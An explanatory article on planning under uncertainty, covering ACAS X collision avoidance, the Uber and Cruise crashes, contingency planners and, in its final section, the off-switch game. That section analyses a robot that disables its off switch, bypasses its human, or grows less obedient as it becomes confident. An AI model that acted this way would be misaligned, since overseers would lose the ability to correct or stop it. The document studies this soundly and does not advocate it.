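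Either system can do better in a single encounter, so totals over many encounters are more informative. The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues includes one encounter in which TCAS prevents a near-collision and the optimised logic fails to. In a million simulated head-on encounters with perfect sensors, TCAS reversed its advisories 197,315 times and the optimised logic 9,569 times. But the optimised logic strengthened its advisories more than twice as often as TCAS, 92,946 times compared with 40,470.

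### Pilots who do not follow the advisory

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had instructed them to, and the second crew followed TCAS and also descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that reversing the second crew's instruction from descend to climb would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic did not allow it.

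The year before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people missed each other by metres after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, as FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* recounts. After Überlingen, engineers modified TCAS to handle that situation.

TCAS failed to recover from a wrong assumption about what a pilot would do. ACAS X looks up the cost of each option in a table every second, including the cost of reversing an advisory. With the 2011 cost values, it reverses an advisory as soon as doing so lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. In the version for intruders without a collision avoidance system, the model assumes that the intruder follows no advisories and accelerates up or down at random. The table therefore already has an entry for an intruder that descends unexpectedly, and the designers need no special rule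 for it.

Encounters like Überlingen are harder because both aircraft have a collision avoidance system and the two systems must coordinate. If TCAS issues a climb advisory to one crew, it sends the other aircraft a message not to climb. The airliner version of ACAS X uses the same messages so that it can work alongside TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tried a plan in which both aircraft follow their advisories. This plan needs fewer alerts but relies on the other crew complying, so whether ACAS X recovers depends on what its designers assume about pilots.

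*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, treats the pilot's response delay as random. The simplest alternative is to assume that pilots respond to a first advisory after exactly 5 seconds and to later ones after exactly 3. In the paper's model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so at each one-second update. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but one pilot in six has not responded after ten updates. The system uses its own aircraft's vertical speed to update its belief about whether the pilot is complying.

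Under the fixed delay, an alert in the last 5 seconds is useless, so the simple model issues none. With a spread of response times, some pilots respond at once, so a late alert may still help. The researchers also compared assuming that pilots who have not yet reacted to a reversal stop manoeuvring with assuming that they carry on in the old direction. Under the second assumption, the table includes reversals in more states, because the system has to allow time for the aircraft to keep going the wrong way.

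They tested the tables on half a million encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic based on nine months of radar data. The figures here are for the version in which slow pilots stop manoeuvring:

| Logic | Near-collisions per million encounters, fixed response times | Near-collisions per million encounters, varied response times |
|---|---|---|
| Table built for fixed times | 58 | 140 |
| Table built for varied times | 59 | 72 |
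| TCAS | 113 | 269 |

Planning for varied pilot responses roughly halves the risk when pilots do not respond on time, and makes almost no difference to safety when they do. It slightly raises the share of encounters with an alert, from 11.5% to 12.9%. A table built on a single assumed response time is more than twice as dangerous if pilots do not respond as assumed, though it is still safer than TCAS.

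None of these models includes a pilot who deliberately manoeuvres against the advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge the omission and warn that the filter may become unstable when the models cannot account for the observed behaviour. They suggest building a better model from radar recordings of real responses. Those responses may vary widely. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed* cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded to advisories weakly or incorrectly.

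### How much safer, and with how many alerts

How much the new logic improved on TCAS depends heavily on the test. In simulated encounters with perfect sensors and the same random motion assumed in the table, it had about 50 times fewer near-collisions than TCAS. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos then used the more realistic traffic model, added sensor errors, and compared two estimates of the time to closest approach, a full distribution and a single number.

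| Logic | Near-collisions per million, perfect sensors | Near-collisions per million, noisy sensors | Encounters with an alert, perfect sensors | Encounters with an alert, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with a distribution over time | 61 | 70 | 12% | 20% |
| Table with a single time | 37 | 34 | 40% | 39% |
| TCAS | 154 | 143 | 47% | 50% |

With noisy sensors, the version with the distribution was about twice as safe as TCAS and alerted less than half as often. The noise made it alert more often but only slightly less safe. The version with a single estimated time was safer still but alerted pilots nearly twice as often as the version with the distribution. The researchers also varied the penalty for an alert, using random encounters and perfect sensors. When the penalty was low, the two versions performed almost identically. When the system could alert only sparingly, the version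 with the distribution prevented more near-collisions.

The distribution was also more sensitive to sensor noise, because it relied on bearing measurements to work out the intruder's heading, whereas the single estimate used only range and closing speed. In the random encounters, many of which were head-on, the same sensor noise raised near-collisions from 1 to 29 per million with the distribution and from 1 to 8 per million with the single estimate. When the noise was high, the system sometimes misjudged the heading and issued no alert for a dangerous intruder.

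By 2012, the team had tuned the system further against recorded radar data, realistic traffic models and deliberately difficult encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues report a risk ratio (the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it) of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. The risk with ACAS X was therefore about 46% lower than with TCAS. They also write that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", but 54% appears to be the ratio of the two risks. They report 40% fewer alerts overall, although the counts they plot by type of encounter imply a reduction of at most 34%.

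| Type of encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft keeping 500 ft apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| Aircraft keeping 1,000 ft apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

The 2,783 extra alerts on parallel approaches occurred because the designers had not included such approaches in the model. They had left them out because the aircraft fly close together but pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. As a result, the model could not distinguish a pilot lined up with the next runway from one who might turn at any moment. This misspecification errs on the side of caution, but too many alerts can lead operators to switch off the advisories, which removes the protection altogether. They already had to do this with TCAS on some parallel approaches. The team proposed using a separate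 table for the aircraft on the neighbouring runway and the ordinary table for all other traffic.

All these results come from simulations by the laboratory that designed the new logic. They are strong evidence that the new logic handles the modelled encounters better than TCAS, but they can't show how often real traffic departs from the models.

### From tables to aircraft

A table is easier for manufacturers to install than a rulebook because they have little code to write, can check their version against a set of test encounters, and can update it by loading a new table. But it is harder to read, because an engineer can't look through millions of numbers and see whether they make sense. The designers therefore plotted the recommended action for slices of the table, and found the notch in those plots. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected that certification would still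 require simulations and flight tests, and that the aviation community would also need confidence in the method that generated the table.

For a first flight test, planned for 2013, the FAA hired a TCAS manufacturer to put the new logic into an existing TCAS unit. Because the unit kept its old sensors, any difference in performance would come from the logic alone. FAA aircraft were to fly planned encounters, including forced reversals and parallel approaches, against intruders with and without TCAS.

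Approval took much longer. The FAA's equipment standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs under the old standard. In May 2025 it reported that nobody had applied for certification under the ACAS Xa standard and that a revised version, aligned with Europe's, was under review. Since March 2025, European rules have allowed airliners to carry either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

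In the United States, interest grew after a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan Airport in January 2025. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act, which would require ACAS X on large jets and on regional aircraft with 30 or more seats that already have to carry TCAS. The act would also require equipment that receives the satellite-based positions other aircraft broadcast. AVI-GO's *ALERT Act Passes House; Business Jet Operators Temporarily Exempt from Mandatory Retrofit* (2026) described the act's prospects in the Senate as uncertain.

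ACAS Xa might not have prevented that collision. In a simulation that the FAA presented to accident investigators, a prototype of the helicopter version warned the helicopter's crew of nearby traffic 73 seconds before impact. But both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress climb and descend advisories below a set altitude. FlightGlobal quotes the FAA's programme manager, Neal Suchy, as saying that neither system would have issued one in this case unless the designers lowered that limit.

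## Self-driving cars: two crashes, and planners that prepare for several futures

Unlike airliners, which report their altitude to one another by radio, people crossing a road don't transmit anything, so a self-driving car has to work out from its sensors what each nearby object is and where it is going. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software typically works in stages: perception detects and labels objects, prediction estimates their paths, and planning chooses the car's own path. In two well-documented crashes, one stage settled on a wrong answer and a later stage acted on it.

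### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

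| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
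| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, it planned to steer right around her. By 1.2 seconds before, she was too far across the lane for this to work, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The prediction stage generated several possible paths for each object, based on the object's earlier positions and its likely goal. But the goal depended on a single label. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. This happened several times in four seconds, and each time the software in effect treated the woman as a new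 object with no known speed.

Keeping the earlier positions would not have been enough on its own. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the same label long enough to build up some history, and it still predicted that she would move along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had continuously labelled the person a pedestrian. PBL, in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, points out that this design did not allow for a rule that brakes for anything on a collision course, whatever its label.

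### Tracking the label and the motion together

A tracker can instead keep one estimate of an object's position and velocity, whatever the label, alongside a probability for each label. Suppose the camera and lidar evidence is confusing and gives these probabilities, and the designer has assumed how often each kind of object in a traffic lane turns out to be crossing the road:

| Label | Probability of label | Chance of crossing, given the label | Product |
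|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Bicycle | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The products add up to a 16.8% chance that the object is crossing. Now suppose it moves sideways at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, and each position reading has a typical error of 0.2 m. Two readings half a second apart show a sideways shift of 0.7 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, this shift is more probable for an object crossing at walking pace than for one with no sideways motion by a factor of

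$$\exp\left(\frac{0.7^2}{4 \times 0.2^2}\right) \approx 21$$

This raises the chance of crossing to 81%. After one second the shift is 1.4 m, the factor is over 200,000, and crossing is practically certain. Real position errors include more outliers than a bell curve would produce, for instance when the lidar switches from the bicycle's front wheel to its rear one. A careful designer would therefore limit how far two readings can move the belief.

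Changing the label does not erase the velocity here, because the velocity never depended on the label. The motion also helps to determine the label. Once it is certain that the object is crossing, the probability of "vehicle" falls from 0.40 to 0.05 and that of "pedestrian" rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

Even a designer who wrongly assumed that only pedestrians cross roads could predict the crossing this way. The estimated chance of crossing would start at 5%, then rise to 53% after half a second and almost to certainty after a second, because the 10% still assigned to "pedestrian" could explain the sideways motion. Uber's software passed on only one label at a time, which left every other label with a probability of zero.

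By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had been tracking the woman for a second. At its speed and under Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching her. A tracker like this one would have left the car roughly two seconds to spare.

### A fixed second of delay

When the software did predict a collision, it delayed braking for one second if the situation was an emergency. Uber called this action suppression. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them.

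If the hazard remained after that one second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the severity of an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The concern was reasonable, since a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

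A delay can reduce false alarms, but how long it should last depends on how much time is left. Suppose a needless emergency stop has a cost of 1 and a full-speed collision a cost of 500, and that braking at once would halve the harm of a collision. If *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, the average costs are

$$\text{brake now: } (1-p) + 250p, \qquad \text{wait one second: } 500p$$

Braking at once is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/251, or about 0.4%. Two seconds earlier, the car could have watched for another half-second and still stopped in time, so waiting would have added almost no risk and might have prevented a false alarm. A delay chosen this way shrinks to zero as the spare time runs out, as in the ACAS X table. Uber's delay lasted one second regardless of the evidence, and it began only when the car was already in an emergency.

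But the delay mattered less than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the faster build-up Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

### What Uber changed, and what the NTSB blamed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later with changes to each of these parts. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian who is not at a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. It also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber told the NTSB that the number of false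 alarms did not rise at that speed.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. It began braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. But this simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped, because the new software also labelled her correctly and Uber had changed several things at once.

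The car's ordinary Volvo safety system might also have been enough. Uber had switched it off during autonomous driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, the automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, later than if the car had predicted her path well, but early enough to let her get past in most cases.

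The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her as the probable cause, not the software. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

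### San Francisco, October 2023

In the second crash, the car failed to recover from an error. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted version of the resulting root-cause report with California's utilities regulator.

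According to Exponent, the taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its collision software used the object tracking from just before contact to determine where the impact had occurred. By then the car's body hid all of her but a raised leg from the lidar, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal impact with a person, but because it had recorded a side impact, it looked for a place to pull over.

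The taxi was already in the outermost lane, which should have been an acceptable place to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. As a result, the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact but set off again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

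In this crash, the software was wrong about the pedestrian's position, not her label. Exponent ruled out the unsteady label as a cause of the second movement because, after a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as though it were a pedestrian. If the software had given some probability to both a side impact and a person under the car, it could have chosen differently. Suppose it gives the side impact an 80% chance and the person under the car 20%. Staying in the lane has a penalty of 1, because it blocks traffic. Pulling over has no penalty after a side impact and a penalty of 100 if someone is underneath, which averages to 20. Staying is therefore the better hedge unless the chance of a person underneath is below 1%.

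Evidence against the side impact also arrived while the taxi was moving. Its front wheel spun at 3.8 seconds because the woman's body resisted the motion. If such a slip has a 50% chance of occurring when someone is trapped and a 1% chance otherwise, it raises the probability that someone is trapped from 20% to 93%. Cruise's software did not represent that possibility. By 5.8 seconds, one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car. That misdiagnosis led the taxi to stop, correctly, at 8.8 seconds. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

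Koopman says the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. He argues that it should have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving again, but it waited only about a twentieth of a second. Waiting for permission would be a simple form of delay that a car could use without calculating any probabilities.

Exponent concludes that a typical human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact, and that the taxi might not have been able to either. But Exponent also calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as the woman landed in its lane, rather than 0.25 seconds before. Koopman emphasises this gap because makers of automated cars often cite fast reactions as a safety advantage. The software also failed to consider that the Nissan might hit the woman. Nearly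 two seconds before that collision, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with it, but the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice on the website of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, and this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car. Another NHTSA document quotes Cruise as saying that the updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

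### One start, several endings

A car with an accurate belief still has to decide how to act on it. Many planners use model predictive control (MPC), in which they plan several seconds ahead, carry out the first part of the plan, and then plan again with new data. An ordinary MPC planner produces only one path, so if a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, it has to plan for one outcome or find a path that is safe for both.

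A contingency planner produces a tree instead. All its plans share a first stretch, because the car can only do one thing at a time, and then they divide into a branch for each hypothesis. *RACP* (2024), whose title stands for risk-aware contingency planning, describes the cost of such a plan as having a shared part and a part for each possible intention of the other road users. In simplified form, the planner minimises

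$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\lambda}(\tau^{\lambda}_{t_b:T})$$

Here *τ* is the car's path, *λ* is an intention such as "crosses" or "stays", *p*(*λ*) is its probability, *t_b* is the time when the plan branches and *T* is the end of the plan. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) traces planning over a tree of scenarios to control engineering in the late 1990s, where its early uses were mainly in chemical processes.

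Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and a pedestrian stands at the kerb 17 m ahead. There is a 20% chance that she will step out, and after one second the car's sensors will be able to tell whether she will. The car can brake at up to 6 m/s². To keep the ride smooth, the planner tries to minimise the square of the braking rate in the first second plus the square of the rate afterwards.

| Plan | Braking in the first second (m/s²) | Braking afterwards if she crosses | Braking afterwards if she stays | Average penalty |
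|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume she stays | 0 | 7.1, more than the car can manage | 0 | Unsafe |
| Shared start, then branch | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One path that is safe either way | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 17.3 |

The first plan is best for the most likely future, but the car hits the pedestrian if she steps out. Under the last plan, the car brakes to stop for every pedestrian at the kerb. Its average penalty is 10.4 even with constant replanning, which lets the car release the brake after a second if she stays. With the tree, the car first brakes gently, at 1.4 m/s². This is a hedge, because it is more braking than the car needs if she stays and less than would be ideal if she crosses.

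The size of the hedge depends on the probability that she crosses. At 50%, the best initial braking is about 2.2 m/s². At 2%, minimizing the penalty alone would give only 0.25 m/s², but the car would then be unable to stop if she stepped out, so the planner has to use at least 0.63 m/s². The probability therefore affects how much comfort the planner gives up, while the requirement to be able to stop applies to every branch, however unlikely. Phiquepal and Toussaint's planner combines the two in the same way, so it can be less cautious than one that prepares only for the worst case and still meet the safety requirement.

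The example also shows the value of the missing information. A car that could tell immediately whether she would cross would have an average penalty of 3.5, about 3.1 lower than a car that waits a second to find out.

### When to branch

The branching time is an assumption about when the car will have enough evidence to tell the hypotheses apart. If this time is set too early, the planner relies on evidence that the car won't have yet.

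Suppose the planner in the example assumes that it will be clear after half a second whether the pedestrian will cross, when it really takes a full second. The plan now brakes at only about 0.35 m/s², because the car could still stop comfortably if the answer came by then. At half a second there is still no answer, so the car follows the likelier branch and stops braking. When the pedestrian steps out at one second, the car needs to brake at 6.8 m/s² to stop in time, but its maximum is 6. A planner that recalculates at half a second can still stop in time by braking again at once, but it then needs almost the full 6 m/s² if she crosses.

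*RACP* also warns that a badly chosen branching time can put the car on the wrong branch and cause a collision. Branching too late makes the car more cautious than necessary, and a plan that never branches is the timid plan in the table.

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a planner that postpones the decision as long as possible. For each prediction, the planner finds the stretches of road that would be free at each moment, called a driving corridor. It then calculates how long the car can wait before choosing between the corridors. The calculation uses the car's strongest acceleration for the corridor that makes the most progress and its strongest braking for the one that makes the least. An overlap between two corridors at one moment isn't enough to let the car wait, because staying in one may require a different speed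 from staying in the other.

In the pedestrian example, a car that keeps its speed has 0.87 seconds before it can no longer stop in time. If it brakes gently from the start, at 1.4 m/s², it has 1.24 seconds. The sensors need one second to detect the pedestrian's intention, so hedging with gentle braking lets the car delay its decision until it knows what she intends.

### What the newer planners add

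A tree takes more computation than a single path, and a car has to finish computing each plan before conditions change. Phiquepal and Toussaint therefore allow only one branching point in their driving planner. They assume that the car can observe everything after that point, much as QMDP does, so the planner would not make the car edge forward just to see past a parked van. They also divide the problem so that a computer can work on the branches in parallel while keeping them identical on the stretch they share.

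Their method is meant for a moderate number of distinct hypotheses. If ten pedestrians might each step out or stay, there are 1,024 combinations, and a tree with a branch for each would be impractical. General POMDP solvers such as POMCP can handle much larger beliefs but have more difficulty producing smooth, precise motion. Phiquepal and Toussaint see the two approaches as complementary, and add that simpler uncertainty, such as small errors in an object's position, often needs only a safety margin.

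Weighting each branch by its probability also treats a 1% chance of a cost of 100 the same as a certain cost of 1, though a designer may not regard these as equally acceptable. *RACP* adds a measure of risk to the contingency plan to manage the trade-off between safety and efficiency.

Most of these planners get their list of futures from a separate prediction stage and treat other road users' behaviour as unaffected by what the car does. In dense traffic that is often wrong, since a driver may make room for a car that starts to merge. *CoPlanner* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model, the type of generative network behind many image generators, to produce futures for the car and its neighbours together. It samples several short opening segments, then several longer continuations of each. For each opening segment, it chooses a plan for the car that begins with that segment and performs well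 across all of its continuations. With 5 openings and 10 continuations of each, it would compare 50 joint futures.

All of these methods depend on the possibilities they start with. In Tempe, a contingency planner given only the predictions "stationary" and "along the left lane" would have had no branch in which the woman crossed, and so no reason to slow down. A planner that samples possible futures can also miss an unlikely one by chance, as a particle filter can.

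### Belief planning at intersections

Planners that keep a belief about other drivers are older than these trees. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless cars, some teams handled intersections with hand-written rules that switched the car from one mode to another. Bouton and colleagues (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, note that these rules almost led to an accident. The team, which included Mykel Kochenderfer, who also worked on ACAS X, treated a junction without traffic lights as a POMDP and solved it as the car drove, using a sampling method similar to POMCP. Intersections account for 40% of driving accidents, according to their paper, and much of the difficulty is that a car cannot be sure what other drivers will do.

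Suppose a driver approaching the junction is equally likely to give way or to carry on. A driver who intends to give way slows down in any half-second with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't with probability 0.2. Each half-second of slowing therefore multiplies the odds that the driver will give way by four. If the car gains 1 point by going first and loses 100 in a collision, it should go only when the probability that the other driver will give way exceeds 99%. Four half-seconds of slowing in a row raise that probability to 99.6%. A car that always waits for a six-second gap in the traffic wouldn't use this evidence, and might still be waiting after the other driver had stopped for it.

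A belief can also include road users whom the sensors have not detected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* adds a special state for a car or pedestrian that is absent from the scene but might enter it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) also replaces the hand-built belief update with a learned one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a cyclist is approaching from the right, and a parked van hides 40% of the places where the cyclist could be. If the sensors see nobody in the other 60%, the chance becomes

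$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} = 0.146$$

A tracker that lists only detected objects gives the planner an empty road, which amounts to assigning any undetected object a probability of zero. A planner that receives a probability of 14.6% has a reason to slow down beside the van.

The 2019 system's belief covers only what the sensors might have missed or measured badly. The system puts uncertainty about how people will behave into the transition model, as random future motion. A contingency planner, by contrast, treats an intention such as "will cross" as a fact that is already settled but not yet visible. This suits a pedestrian who has made up her mind, while random motion better describes one who is still hesitating. For busy junctions, the 2019 system first learns to handle one car and one pedestrian, then reuses that solution for scenes with many of each.

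### End-to-end driving networks

A single end-to-end driving network replaces the separate stages, turning sensor data into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human drivers. Companies also use "end-to-end" to describe a single stage. For example, Exponent describes Cruise's prediction model as end-to-end, but a separate planning system chose the taxi's path.

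If the drivers in the recordings slow down when someone is standing at the kerb, a network of this kind can learn to do the same without calculating the chance that the pedestrian will cross. Its behaviour may look just like the hedge in the pedestrian example, but that doesn't show whether its activations contain something like a belief.

Training on recordings can also go wrong when human drivers do different things in the same situation. If half of them pass a stopped van on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise the average squared distance from the human path will learn to aim at the van. Designers can avoid this by having the network propose several paths with a score for each, or by using a model that samples whole paths, as *CoPlanner* does. The car then follows one path and plans again a moment later. The scores apply to the car's own options, though, so they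 don't directly give the probability that someone will cross.

This makes a crash harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a few tenths of a second because Uber's software had recorded a label and a predicted path at every step. A network that outputs only a path leaves no such record. Many designers therefore train their networks to report detected objects and predicted motions as well, which engineers can inspect. But these reports may not explain the car's actions unless the network uses them to choose its path.

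## Robots that are unsure what their user wants

A robot can be unsure what its user wants even when it knows where everything is. It can treat the user's preferences as a hidden state, as the dialogue systems did with a caller's request. Its belief about those preferences can determine whether it acts at once, asks first or lets someone switch it off.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or announce the action and wait, which gives her the chance to press the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise value for the human, so they have no conflict of interest.

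A rational human lets the action go ahead if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth either *U* or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that decides for itself has to choose before it knows *U*, so it can get only the larger of the average *U* and 0. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, its average can't be less than either the average *U* or 0:

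$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

Suppose *U*, the action's value to the human, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 4 is the value of the information in her decision.

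A robot that is certain *U* is +10 expects to get 10 whether it acts or defers to the human, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it also thinks the human might press the switch by mistake, it expects to do better by disabling the switch. A robot that passes only the most likely value of *U* to its planner has the same problem, even though the evidence leaves a 40% chance of harm.

### Humans who make mistakes

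Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the value of *U*. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.4 \times 10 \times e \;=\; 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. In general, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, it should defer when *e* is below 1 − *p*, which means the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it went ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

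A fixed error rate is a simplification. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) makes a similar one, giving the human a fixed probability of acting rationally. In the original model, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake:

$$P(\text{human allows the action}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

In this formula, *e* is the usual mathematical constant and *β* measures how unreliable the human is. When *β* is 5, she chooses wrongly 12% of the time if 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time if only 1 point is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

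A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance that the action is good, and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting is then worth 9 points on average, and deferring is worth 8.5. If the designer had fixed the robot's belief at 60%, it would defer anyway and lose an average of half a point each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

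The human may also lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that helps someone delete files. Only she knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the robot knows which system its code will work on. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
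|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, the human does best by approving only when her system is new, which earns 1 on average. If the robot runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75. So a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly and earn 2. But Garber and colleagues show that a more limited communication channel can make the robot defer less often, and so can giving the human more information.

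### How the incentive can disappear

As the robot learns, it has less reason to defer. Once it is 95% sure that an action is good, it defers only to a human who errs less than 5% of the time, and at 99% the limit is 1%. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider this desirable if the robot's model is right. In their simulations, a human repeatedly gives orders, and the robot uses them to estimate how much she cares about each feature of an action. It gradually becomes less obedient until it follows only her best orders. It earns more reward than a robot that always obeys.

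If the robot's model leaves out something its user cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

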